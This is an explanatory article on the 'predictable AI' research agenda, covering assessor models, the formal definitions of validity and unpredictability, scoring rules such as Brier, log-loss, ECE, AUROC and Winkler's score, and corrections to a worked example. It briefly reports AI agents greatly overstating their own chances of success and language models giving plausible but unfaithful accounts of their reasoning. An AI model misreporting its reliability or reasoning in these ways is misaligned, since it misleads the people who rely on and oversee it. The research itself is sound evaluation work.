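# Predictable artificial intelligence: the research agenda on anticipating when AI systems succeed, fail or cause harm

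## What does the predictable AI agenda propose?

Predictable AI is a research agenda about foreseeing when an AI system will succeed, fail or cause harm. Its proponents, most of them in Valencia and Cambridge, want a forecast for each particular use of a system, if possible before the system runs. They treat the quality of that forecast as a goal in its own right and rank it above the system's average performance. The fullest statement of the agenda is *Predictable artificial intelligence* by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

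The agenda's running example is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars, labelled A to F. All six score 62.5% on average over the same range of roads and weather, but they fail in different conditions. Car A's success depends mostly on how winding the road is, and a simple S-shaped curve fitted to that one feature predicts it well. Fog predicts car B's success in the same way. Predicting C and D takes both features. For E and F, neither feature helps much, alone or in a simple combination; a more complicated pattern may exist, or there may be none. On a foggy evening, someone could therefore decide sensibly whether to take car B, but would have little more than the 62.5% average to go on for car E.

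*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary cars. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The paper criticises average scores in general. Suppose an agent finds its way to a reward in 50 trials out of 100, then passes 1,000 more trials in which the reward lies directly in front of it. Its success rate jumps to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. The paper also compares two real programs, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, from a 2019 competition in which programs hunt for rewards in a simulated arena. They had similar success rates on simple retrieval tasks, but Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes followed hardly any pattern that the researchers could find.

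The agenda calls a single case put to an AI system an *instance*, such as one car journey or one question to a chatbot. A *task* is a collection of instances, so adding two numbers is a task and "712+123=" is an instance of it. *Validity* is a measurable outcome that someone cares about, such as safe arrival for the cars, or correctness, fairness, energy use or response time. *Expected validity* is the average of that outcome over a stated mix of instances, systems and users. All six cars have the same expected validity.

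The car's driving software is the *base system*, the system that performs the task. An *assessor* is a second model that takes a description of the coming journey and estimates the probability that the base system will complete it validly. One way to build an assessor is to train a model on the conditions and outcomes of past journeys. In *Let’s Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, an interview by Barbara Steffen, the senior figure behind the agenda describes the assessor as a kind of monitor or adviser that warns the user when a system is about to fail. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect ordinary chatbot users to work this out themselves, since a user who always knew when the answer was right would have little need for the chatbot.

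An assessor needs to predict whether the car's passengers will arrive, not how the car will drive. Nobody can forecast every braking point or pedestrian on a journey, and passengers do not need to know these details. Zhou and colleagues rely heavily on this distinction between outcome and behaviour, because in many uses people want the behaviour itself to be surprising. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for something original, but would like to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience.

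### Provable, probable and predictable validity

Zhou and colleagues contrast their aim, predictable validity, with two older ones. A *provably valid* system can be shown to be correct on every input, which for a car means that every journey succeeds. A *probably valid* system is correct on average, to a stated degree, which is what most machine-learning tests measure. A *predictably valid* system may fail often, but people know where it is valid and can limit its use to those cases. Their example is a delivery robot that sometimes loses parcels but is still useful if its owner can tell beforehand which deliveries it will complete.

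Proponents of predictable AI think that proving a general-purpose AI system correct is out of reach, partly because nobody has written a complete specification of what it should do in every case. Users also don't expect one system to work on everything. If a car completes 99.9% of its journeys, that average matters to the manufacturer and the insurer, but it does little to help a passenger decide whether to set off tonight, because the passenger still doesn't know which journey will be the exception.

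Predictable validity, like probable validity, is statistical. An assessor is itself a statistical model, and researchers judge it by its average error over a stated range of cases. When a well-calibrated assessor gives journeys a 90% chance of success, about one in ten still fails. Predictable validity therefore offers the same kind of guarantee, but it replaces one coarse average with many finer ones, each tied to conditions that the user can observe. How useful this is depends on how much the finer averages differ. They differ widely for car A, but for car E a well-calibrated assessor that uses only fog and bends would predict a chance of success close to 62.5% for every journey.

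A system can be predictable without being good, since a car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable. The goal is therefore to pair a base system that is valid often enough with an assessor that predicts when it will be valid.

### From assessors to a research agenda

The assessor predates the agenda. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced it in *Training on the Test Set*, published in a track for speculative "blue sky" papers at AAAI, a large AI conference. The title is provocative because machine-learning practice forbids training a system on its test examples, which would make its test score mean little. The three researchers keep that rule for the base system but use its test results to train a second model, the assessor. Given a profile of a system and a description of a new situation, the assessor estimates how likely each result is. The researchers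 thought that testers discarded most of what they had learned by reducing thousands of results to one score, and they proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

On 20 December 2022 Hernández-Orallo announced the "Predictable AI" initiative in a reply on the mailing-list thread *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)*. The organisers came from two research centres in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and two in Valencia, the AI institute VRAIN and the research network ValGRAI. The opening event, "Predictable AI: Evaluation, Anticipation and Control", was scheduled for 8 March 2023, according to *Predictable AI*, a notice from the Spanish association for artificial intelligence (AEPIA). According to the programme on CSER's website, the morning session,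 "Predictable AI Systems", included assessors and uncertainty estimation, and the afternoon session, "Predictable AI Futures", covered scaling laws (regularities in how AI improves with more computing power and data), control, liability and future risks. The speakers included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and the European Commission.

Zhou and colleagues still count both the outcome of a single command and the state of the whole field several years ahead as things to predict. Most of their examples concern single systems in particular uses, where they see a clearer break with current practice and a more immediate benefit.

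The journal received the manuscript of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* on 2 October 2023 and accepted it on 26 January 2026. The preprint went online in October 2023. The paper's fifteen authors include all three inventors of the assessor, as well as Burnell and Burden, who drew the first two cars.

A revision of the preprint that cites work from 2024 begins its mathematics with the most general case, in which populations of systems, users and tasks evolve over time. The journal version starts with one system, one user and one instance, and moves the general case to an appendix. It adds a table of reasons why outcomes should be easier to predict than behaviour, and a second worked example, in which a classifier routes consumer complaints to departments. It also names three kinds of validity (provable, probable and predictable), whereas the preprint's introduction refers only to full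 verification and average accuracy.

A smaller edit, to the caption of the drawing of the six cars, is perhaps more telling. The preprint's caption includes the question "Which one is the most predictable and hence better?" In the journal's caption, the question is only which scenarios are easy to predict from fog and bends. This removes the inference from "more predictable" to "better" from the caption, although both versions hold that a more predictable system is preferable if all else is equal, and both abstracts still put predictability ahead of performance.

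### How it differs from neighbouring fields

Several older fields also try to make AI systems less surprising. Zhou and colleagues list how their agenda differs from each, though some of these differences are more convincing than others.

Explainable AI tries to find out why a system made a particular decision and to justify it, typically after something has gone wrong. Predictable AI, as its proponents describe it, works beforehand and need not run the system at all. That is a fair description of emphasis but too strict as a definition, because the agenda also admits *reactive* predictors, such as content filters, that judge an output after the system has produced it. Users may not separate the two aims either. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and predictability came up without being mentioned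 in the question. One participant expected the system to become more and more predictable with experience. A firmer difference is that predictions are usually easier to check than explanations, as Hernández-Orallo says. A forecast can be compared with what happens, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning by imitating how people explain themselves, and it is hard to show that the account is false.

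Interpretability researchers look inside a system for the mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. An assessor can ignore that mechanism and use other information, such as the weather or a rival car's record. The two fields have different goals but share some tools. Zhou and colleagues count probes among their possible predictors. A probe is a small model that reads a network's internal activity, in this case to tell whether the network is about to succeed. They also hope that interpretability will help developers build more predictable systems.

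Uncertainty estimation is the related field hardest to distinguish from predictable AI. In its methods, a model attaches a probability to its own answer, and much of this work already forecasts success case by case, as the agenda proposes. Zhou and colleagues reply that their agenda covers more than success, allows forecasts before the system runs, and applies to any kind of AI, whereas self-estimates usually depend on particular machine-learning techniques.

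The point about timing has weakened, because an agent can evidently give a forecast without doing the task first. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. The estimates made beforehand, with strictly less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though not always by a significant margin. But the forecasts may not be trustworthy, since some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%.

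Dependence on technique is not a firm boundary either. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a method that does not need access to a system's internals. It samples the system's answers repeatedly, applies a rule for what counts as acceptable, and uses a small set of calibration cases to certify how reliably the most frequent answer is acceptable. With 500 such cases, the certified level is within 0.002 of the rate observed in testing. However, the method has to run the system many times, and its main figure describes an agent on a whole task. In the agenda's terms, this figure is probable validity, and it would not distinguish a good evening for car B from a bad one.

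Other researchers have combined predictable AI with uncertainty estimation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes predictability one component of reliability, on grounds similar to the agenda's: good average performance has limited value if users cannot anticipate the failures. The researchers use a common measure from uncertainty estimation. They collect a confidence score for each task and calculate how often a success received a higher score than a failure. Uncertainty estimation was on the programme of the agenda's founding event, and Zhou and colleagues list self-estimation as one of three sources of prediction, alongside humans and external models. It therefore makes more sense to see uncertainty estimation as part of the agenda than as a rival. The agenda adds separate assessors, which can predict safety or cost as well as correctness and can learn from the records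 of many systems at once.

Formal verification has less in common with predictable AI. Its practitioners try to prove that a system meets a written specification, while an assessor only estimates where the system is likely to do well. Predictable AI still requires a definition of what counts as valid, because somebody has to label past results as successes or failures before an assessor can learn from them. This is less demanding than writing a full specification, since people can often judge a result that they could not have defined in advance. When they can't judge it, the assessor has no reliable labels to learn from.

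The most ambitious related approach is Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework from 2024. It would combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires modelling both the system's behaviour and its surroundings, the two things they consider hardest to predict, whereas an assessor predicts directly from the input whether the result will be valid. Their summary of the framework omits the verifier, which supplies the guarantee.

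Verification, like predictable AI, can yield a probability rather than a certainty. The category "guaranteed safety by design" in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes systems that meet their specification only with a guaranteed probability. The two approaches differ in where the probability comes from. To estimate the chance of a safe trip on a foggy mountain road, a verifier would need a defensible model of the fog, the tyres and the other drivers. An assessor would need a log of enough similar trips, and its estimate holds only as long as new trips resemble the ones in the log.

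## How is predictability defined and measured?

Every measure in the agenda is an average over a stated mix of cases, and a different mix can give a different result. Zhou and colleagues call the mix an *ecosystem*, $\mathcal{E}$, and define it as a probability distribution over triples $\langle i, s, u \rangle$ of an instance $i$, a system $s$ and a user $u$. For a fleet of self-driving cars, $i$ is a journey, $s$ is a car with a particular version of the software and $u$ is a passenger. $\mathcal{E}$ gives the frequency of each combination.

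The validity of a case, $V$, is a random variable, because the same car can set out twice on the same road with the same passenger and arrive only once. The function $p(v \mid \langle i,s,u \rangle)$ gives the probability that validity takes the value $v$ in that case. Expected validity is then

$$\mathbb{V}(p,\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle i,s,u\rangle\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\int_v v\; p(v\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle)\,dv\right]$$

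The integral is the average outcome of one case, and the $\mathbb{E}$ in front of it averages over all the cases in the ecosystem. If validity can only be 1 (success) or 0 (failure), the integral is the chance of success in that case, and $\mathbb{V}$ is the success rate. For example, if half of a quiz chatbot's questions are on history and half are on arithmetic, and it answers a history question correctly with probability 0.9 and an arithmetic question with probability 0.3, its expected validity is 0.6.

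### Unpredictability

The figure of 0.6 gives no hint that the chatbot is much better at history. To measure how well someone could foresee its mistakes, Zhou and colleagues define *unpredictability*, $\mathbb{Q}$, as the lowest average loss that any predictor in a given family can reach:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b} A(\hat p), \qquad\text{where}\quad A(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[S(\hat p(V\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle),\,v)\big]$$

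A predictor $\hat p$, such as an assessor, gives a probability for each possible value of $V$. The loss $S$ is a number that is small when the forecast was good, and $A(\hat p)$ is the predictor's average loss when the cases come from $\mathcal{E}$ and each outcome $v$ follows the true probabilities $p$. The family $\mathcal{F}_b$ contains predictors that someone could train and run within a budget $b$, so $\mathbb{Q}$ depends on $p$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{F}_b$. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues say the budget might limit computing power, memory, time, data or the number of parameters.

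The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For a case drawn from the ecosystem, a predictor makes a forecast before the system deals with the case, and the loss compares that forecast with the outcome $v$. Averaging the loss over many cases gives the predictor's expected loss, and $\mathbb{Q}$ is the lowest expected loss of any predictor in the family. If $\mathbb{Q}$ is high, even the best predictor in the family does badly.

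The value of $\mathbb{Q}$ depends on the ecosystem, the system, the validity indicator and the family of predictors. A chatbot that gets only history questions has a different $\mathbb{Q}$ from one that gets a mixture. The same language model may be more predictable for one user than for the public at large, because that user asks different things. It may be easier to forecast whether a car will arrive than whether its passenger will feel sick. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the choice of family by letting $\mathcal{F}_b$ contain logistic regressions (S-shaped curves) with at most $b$ features. Cars A and B then have a low $\mathbb{Q}$ with $b=1$, but cars C and D have a low $\mathbb{Q}$ only with $b=2$.

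Because $\mathbb{Q}$ is a minimum, adding predictors to a family can lower it but never raise it. A chatbot's unpredictability is therefore always relative to the best that a particular group of forecasters could do.

This also makes $\mathbb{Q}$ hard to measure. Nobody can try every predictor in a large family, so measuring a real assessor's loss on enough cases gives only an upper bound on $\mathbb{Q}$. Zhou and colleagues use the average score of a group of human forecasters as a stand-in for $\mathbb{Q}$, although their own definition calls for the best forecaster's score.

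The general version in the journal paper's appendix applies to whole histories of systems, users and outcomes, with a *prediction horizon* $h$ for how far ahead outcomes are predicted. For example, it can express how likely a car is to complete its next trip after five successful trips in a row. It also distinguishes randomness in the behaviour of systems and users from randomness in the validity judgement, such as when human judges disagree about the same answer. The simpler formula is enough for a single question or journey.

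### Scoring a probability forecast

The loss $S$ compares a probability with what actually happened. Let $f_t$ be the forecast probability of success in case $t$, and let the outcome $o_t$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over $N$ cases, the Brier score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (f_t-o_t)^2$$

A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The other common choice is the log-loss:

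$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big[\,o_t\log f_t + (1-o_t)\log(1-f_t)\,\big]$$

The log-loss of the same forecast, using natural logarithms, is about 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure. The log-loss has no upper limit, so a single failure that the forecaster had called impossible makes the whole score infinite. The Brier score of one case is never above 1.

The journal paper prints a minus sign instead of the plus inside the brackets. With the minus sign, the formula would give the best possible score to someone who was certain of success in a case that failed. It must be a misprint, because the paper's numerical example uses the correct form, as does *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020).

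Both scores are *strictly proper scoring rules*. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose that the true chance of success is 0.7. Someone who reports $f$ can expect a Brier score of

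$$0.7(1-f)^2 + 0.3f^2 = (f-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest at $f = 0.7$. The plain difference between forecast and outcome, without the square, lacks this property. Its expected value is $0.7(1-f) + 0.3f = 0.7 - 0.4f$, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain. Counting how often a yes-or-no forecast is right is proper but not strictly so, as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out. All that matters is which side of 0.5 the probability falls on, and forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

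### Randomness and ignorance

Zhou and colleagues use a biased coin to show that even a perfect forecaster has a positive loss. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, a forecaster who knows this still gets an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a log-loss of about 0.61. This loss comes from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that further study cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing information or a weak model, and a better forecaster could reduce it. In the expression above, 0.21 is the loss from the coin's randomness, and $(f-0.7)^2$ is the loss from being wrong about its bias.

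The same split works for a whole ecosystem. If $r$ is the true chance of success in each case and $S$ is the Brier score, then

$$\mathbb{Q} = \mathbb{E}\,[r(1-r)] + \min_{\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b}\mathbb{E}\,[(\hat p-r)^2]$$

For the quiz chatbot, $r(1-r)$ is 0.09 on history questions and 0.21 on arithmetic questions, which averages to 0.15. If the family includes a predictor that forecasts the correct success rate for each type of question, the last term is zero and $\mathbb{Q}$ is 0.15. If each predictor must give a single forecast for all questions, the best forecast is 0.6. This differs from the true success rate by 0.3 on every question, so the last term is 0.09 and $\mathbb{Q}$ rises to 0.24.

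Randomness is harder to tell apart from ignorance in an AI system than in a coin toss. If the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same question, each question would have an $r$ of exactly 0 or 1. The remaining 0.15 would then only mean that nobody had found the finer pattern. Zhou and colleagues say that, in a fully deterministic ecosystem, $\mathbb{Q}$ could approach zero if the family contained all computable predictors and there were enough data and time, but that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), who present *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, also note that apparent randomness can turn out to be ignorance once someone finds a pattern. A high loss from today's assessors is therefore weak evidence that a system's errors are truly random.

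This distinction is also why the agenda favours forecasting outcomes over behaviour. Chance affects both, since another car's sudden manoeuvre can cause an accident nobody could foresee. But Zhou and colleagues argue that chance matters less for a coarse outcome such as safe arrival, and that developers can choose indicators for which more of the uncertainty can be reduced.

### Calibration and ranking

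Researchers rarely report $\mathbb{Q}$ itself. The journal paper's own examples use the Brier score for game-playing agents and OpenAI's GPT-3 models, but AUROC and expected calibration error for 15 language models.

Forecasts are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases with a forecast of 0.8 succeed. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. They take the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. In the notation of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026),

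$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

where $b$ is now a bin rather than a budget, $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in it, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the success rate and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average forecast.

If an AI system answers 60% of quiz questions correctly, an assessor that gives every question a 60% chance of success has a calibration error of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish history questions from arithmetic questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists among the measure's weaknesses that a forecaster can push the error towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time.

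The result also depends on how researchers draw the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the calibration of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the plots differed drastically even though the data were the same. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically, assuming that rain should never be less frequent when the forecast probability is higher.

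*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an assessor gives the quiz chatbot 0.9 on history questions and 0.3 on arithmetic. History accounts for 75% of the chatbot's successes and 12.5% of its failures, so the AUROC is about 0.81. An assessor that gives every question 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

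AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. An assessor that gave 0.99 for history and 0.98 for arithmetic would also get 0.81, although it would be far too confident about arithmetic. For this reason *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* rates AUROC as less useful for deployment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues for ranking: a company can let an agent handle the half of its tasks with the highest confidence and send the rest to human reviewers, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different decisions. The order is enough for the company, but a passenger who will travel only if the chance of safe arrival is at least 99% needs an accurate probability.

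An AUROC also depends on which successes are compared with which failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes a pooled AUROC, which compares every success with every failure, from one that compares only attempts at the same task. A confidence score that only recognises easy tasks can do well on the pooled version, but it cannot tell which of several attempts at one task will work. The pooled figure is therefore relevant to someone deciding which tasks to give an agent, who mainly needs to recognise the easy ones, but misleading for someone deciding whether to trust a particular attempt.

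### The validity envelope

A user wants to know where a system is safe to use, as well as how predictable it is overall. Zhou and colleagues call this region the *validity envelope*. It is the largest part of the ecosystem, $\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma}$, that meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{V}(\hat p,\mathcal{E}^{\omega,\sigma})\ge\omega \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big[S(\hat p(V\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle),v)\big]\le\sigma$$

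The threshold $\omega$ is the lowest acceptable expected validity, and $\sigma$ is the highest acceptable forecasting loss, averaged over the cases in the envelope.

The condition on validity uses $\hat p$, not $p$, so it applies to the validity the assessor predicts rather than the validity the system achieves. Only the limit on the loss keeps the two close, and they can still differ. Suppose a fleet owner sets $\omega$ at 0.9 and $\sigma$ at 0.15, using the Brier score. An assessor that gives every journey a 90% chance of success meets both conditions even if only 82.5% of journeys succeed, because its Brier score is then exactly 0.15. An owner who wants 90% of journeys to succeed would have to set a lower $\sigma$ or check the real success rate separately.

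Both conditions are also averages, so many easy cases can offset a few risky ones. If 80% of journeys have a 99% chance of success and the other 20% have a 54% chance, the average is 90%. With a perfectly calibrated assessor, the Brier score is below 0.06. An envelope with $\omega = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.06$ therefore includes all the journeys, even those that fail almost half the time. A rule that rejects each journey whose predicted chance of success is below 90% would exclude the riskier group. Zhou and colleagues also discuss such thresholds, which are the better safeguard for individual passengers.

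### The complaints router

In the journal paper's second worked example, a language model sends each consumer complaint to one of five departments, which should receive 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the complaints. A choice is valid if the department is correct. Zhou and colleagues measure *predictability* here as the probability that the best predictor in a family correctly predicts whether the model's choice will be valid. This is an accuracy, so higher is better, unlike with $\mathbb{Q}$. They allow all computable predictors, assume the task has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.30, and conclude that predictability can be at most 0.70.

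The table below sets their values beside the accuracy of the simplest possible predictor, one that gives the same verdict on every complaint.

| Router | Complaints routed correctly | Predictability according to Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy of the best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the fourth department | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 (always "wrong") |
| Picks a department at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 (always "wrong") |
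| Always picks the correct department | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (always "right") |
| Always picks an incorrect department | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (always "wrong") |

The value of 0.20 for the random router cannot be right. The router chooses the correct department one time in five, whatever the complaint is about, so a predictor that always says "wrong" is correct 80% of the time. The best predictor for a yes-or-no question can never score below 0.5, because anyone could reverse the verdicts of a worse one. The router's own success rate is 0.20. That is also the chance of guessing which department it will pick, but such a guess predicts the router's behaviour rather than the validity of its choice.

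The constant router is right only when a complaint belongs to the fourth department, which happens 15% of the time. Always predicting that the router is wrong is therefore correct 85% of the time, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.70. A predictor that reads the complaints might do better by spotting some that belong to the fourth department.

The ceiling seems to come from the harder problem of naming the correct department. When nobody can tell whether a complaint belongs to the first department or the second, it is still clear that the fourth is wrong. Predicting this router's failures requires only separating the fourth department's complaints from all the others, which is part of the original classification problem, although Zhou and colleagues say it would require learning that whole problem.

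The last two rows also exceed the ceiling, although their values follow from the definition. A router that is always right is perfectly predictable by a predictor that always predicts "right". But if the correct department depends partly on chance, no router given only the complaint could always be right.

The example's general lesson still holds after the correction, because random behaviour does add uncertainty that no predictor can remove. But the corrected figures are 0.80 for the random router and at least 0.85 for the constant one, a much smaller gap than between the original 0.20 and 0.70. More importantly, both new figures look good even though the predictor uses no information about individual complaints and cannot identify any that the router will handle well. If a system succeeds with frequency $q$, always predicting the more common outcome is right with frequency $q$ or $1-q$,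 whichever is larger. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of predictability, since it will be high for any system that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

### Unpredictability and the success rate

Replacing accuracy with a strictly proper score reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose a steadier chatbot than the quiz chatbot is right 90% of the time on every kind of question, and its errors are random. The best forecast for it is always 0.9, so its $\mathbb{Q}$ under the Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The quiz chatbot, with its uneven performance and 60% success rate, has a $\mathbb{Q}$ of 0.15. The steady chatbot therefore counts as more predictable, even though nobody can foresee any of its errors, while a user of the quiz chatbot can avoid most errors by not asking about arithmetic. The log-loss gives the same ranking, at about 0.33 for the steady chatbot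 and 0.47 for the quiz chatbot.

An old result from weather forecasting explains why. As *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out, the Brier score is the sum of three parts:

$$B = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

*Uncertainty* is the variance of the outcomes, which for a success rate $q$ equals $q(1-q)$. *Resolution* is how much the success rate differs between cases with different forecasts. *Reliability*, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero for the ideal forecasts used here. The score is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, which is $0.09 - 0$ for the steady chatbot and $0.24 - 0.09$ for the uneven one. Only resolution measures how well a forecaster can separate good cases from bad ones, and it is zero for the steady chatbot.

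The uncertainty term is also the score someone would get by always forecasting the average, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as a benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. The agenda's example of six cars does not show the difficulty, because all six succeed 62.5% of the time and so have the same uncertainty, about 0.23. Any difference in $\mathbb{Q}$ between them has to come from resolution.

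A forecaster can get a good Brier score without ranking cases well, as the steady chatbot shows. Its fixed forecast of 0.9 gets a good Brier score with an AUROC of only 0.5. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* wrongly claims that the Brier score rewards agents only when their confidence is both well calibrated and well ranked. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the scale of the Brier score changes with the success rate, which makes it awkward for comparing language models. Their opening illustration nevertheless compares a score of 0.132 for a system that is right 66% of the time with 0.029 for one that is right half the time. The comparison still holds in this case, because always forecasting the average success rate would score 0.22 and 0.25 respectively, so the second system is easier to predict whether judged by its raw score or relative to that baseline.

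$\mathbb{Q}$ does capture one sense of predictability, since someone who had to forecast every answer would be surprised less often by the steady chatbot. But for systems that succeed more than half the time, a higher success rate can lower $\mathbb{Q}$ without making any error easier to foresee. Zhou and colleagues balance $\mathbb{Q}$ against expected validity, but a ranking that combined the two would count that improvement twice.

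The statistician Robert Winkler proposed a remedy in 1994, in *Evaluating Probabilities*. With the usual scores, a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worst when events have a probability of one half, so forecasters who face different events are hard to compare. Winkler's rescaled score measures the improvement over a baseline forecast $c$, for which Pacchiardi and colleagues use the language model's average accuracy. In their Brier version, the score for one case is

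$$W = \frac{(c-o)^2-(f-o)^2}{D}, \qquad D = \begin{cases}(1-c)^2 & \text{if } f>c\\ c^2 & \text{if } f\le c\end{cases}$$

The score's numerator is the baseline's loss minus the assessor's loss. The denominator is the improvement a forecaster would achieve by being certain and correct in the same direction. Over many cases, an assessor that always forecasts the average gets 0, one that does worse gets a negative score, and a perfect one gets 1.

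The best forecast for the steady chatbot is its average, so it scores 0. For the uneven chatbot, $c$ is 0.6 and the expected improvement in the numerator is 0.09 on both subjects. Dividing by 0.16 for history and 0.36 for arithmetic gives 0.56 and 0.25, an average of about 0.41. This reverses the earlier order of the two chatbots, which is correct if the aim is to find out whose errors a user can foresee. AUROC puts them in the same order as Winkler's score, at 0.5 and 0.81, but is unaffected by poor calibration, which lowers Winkler's score.

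A simpler correction is to divide the assessor's improvement in Brier score by the baseline's own score, which gives the uneven chatbot 0.375. Meteorologists call such ratios *skill scores*. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper, so a forecaster can sometimes score better by misreporting. For the Brier score, this advantage fades as the number of forecasts grows. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes that Winkler's score stays strictly proper for any fixed baseline. The baseline can be fixed by calculating it from earlier data. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), for example, uses the event's frequency in the training set.

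There is some evidence that the rescaling works in practice. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) applies it to five years of daily rain forecasts for six American cities, from dry Las Vegas to wet Portland. The rescaled scores rose only slightly with the frequency of rain.

Even so, no rescaling makes forecasts about different sets of events fully comparable. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an analysis of forecasting tournaments, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments in which events occurred with different frequencies. A weaker form of this problem arises even when AI systems answer the same questions, because each system has its own successes and failures to predict. Winkler's score corrects for the number of successes but does not measure how often the system succeeds, so a comparison of two systems must also include their success rates.

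## What can be predicted, and who makes the prediction?

The formula for unpredictability works with any measure of validity and any family of predictors, so anyone using it must decide what to predict, when to predict it, and who or what should predict it. Zhou and colleagues organise these choices into a taxonomy and illustrate it with ten scenarios. Some come from published experiments, and others cover situations that nobody has studied yet. The table below describes five of them, with the time horizons from the preprint.

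| Scenario | Instance | What someone wants to predict | Information for the predictor | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car trip | One journey to the mountains in rain and fog | Safe arrival | Route, weather, traffic, state of the car | Short |
| Data wrangling (putting messy data into a standard format) | One piece of data | Whether a language model's output will be correct | Features of the text, design of the model | Almost none |
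| Content moderation | One prompt | Whether the output will break safety rules | The prompt, safety scores of past answers to similar prompts | Almost none |
| Training the next large language model | A collection of test tasks | Accuracy of a model that does not exist yet | Computing power, amount of training data, size of the model | Long |
| Dependency on a chatbot | Each request from a long-term user | How far the user loses the ability to solve problems alone | Sequence of requests, the user's profile | Long |

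The other scenarios are a student's homework chatbot, teams of AI agents in an online game, the marketing speech, a music video generator and a programming assistant at a software company.

### Outcomes and behaviour

None of the ten scenarios requires a step-by-step forecast of what the system will do. Zhou and colleagues compare three possible targets of prediction. Leaving chance aside, they rate the behaviour of the surroundings as very hard to predict, the behaviour of the AI system as hard, and the validity of the result as "potentially predictable". These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they are reasonable because many different behaviours can lead to the same outcome. If a car chooses at random among ten safe roads, we can predict that it will arrive even though we can't expect to name the right road more than one time in ten.

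The ranking is sometimes reversed. The complaints router that always picks the fourth department behaves perfectly predictably, but whether it is right depends on the complaint. Zhou and colleagues warn that simple models have predictable behaviour but not necessarily predictable validity. A coarse outcome can be hard to predict too. The marketing scenario's target is the number of listeners who buy the product over several months, which also depends on prices and competitors. The company could predict something easier, such as whether the speech will follow the outline, but it would learn less about sales. Zhou and colleagues also warn that researchers may keep changing the inputs and outcomes until they find something predictable.

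One description of the agenda's homework scenario gives the prediction target as the chatbot's accuracy on an exercise, and another gives it as whether students rely on the chatbot sensibly. These are different targets, because a student could know exactly which exercises the chatbot gets wrong and still copy its answers. A forecast of the chatbot's accuracy would therefore not predict how well the student uses it.

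### Five aspects of a prediction

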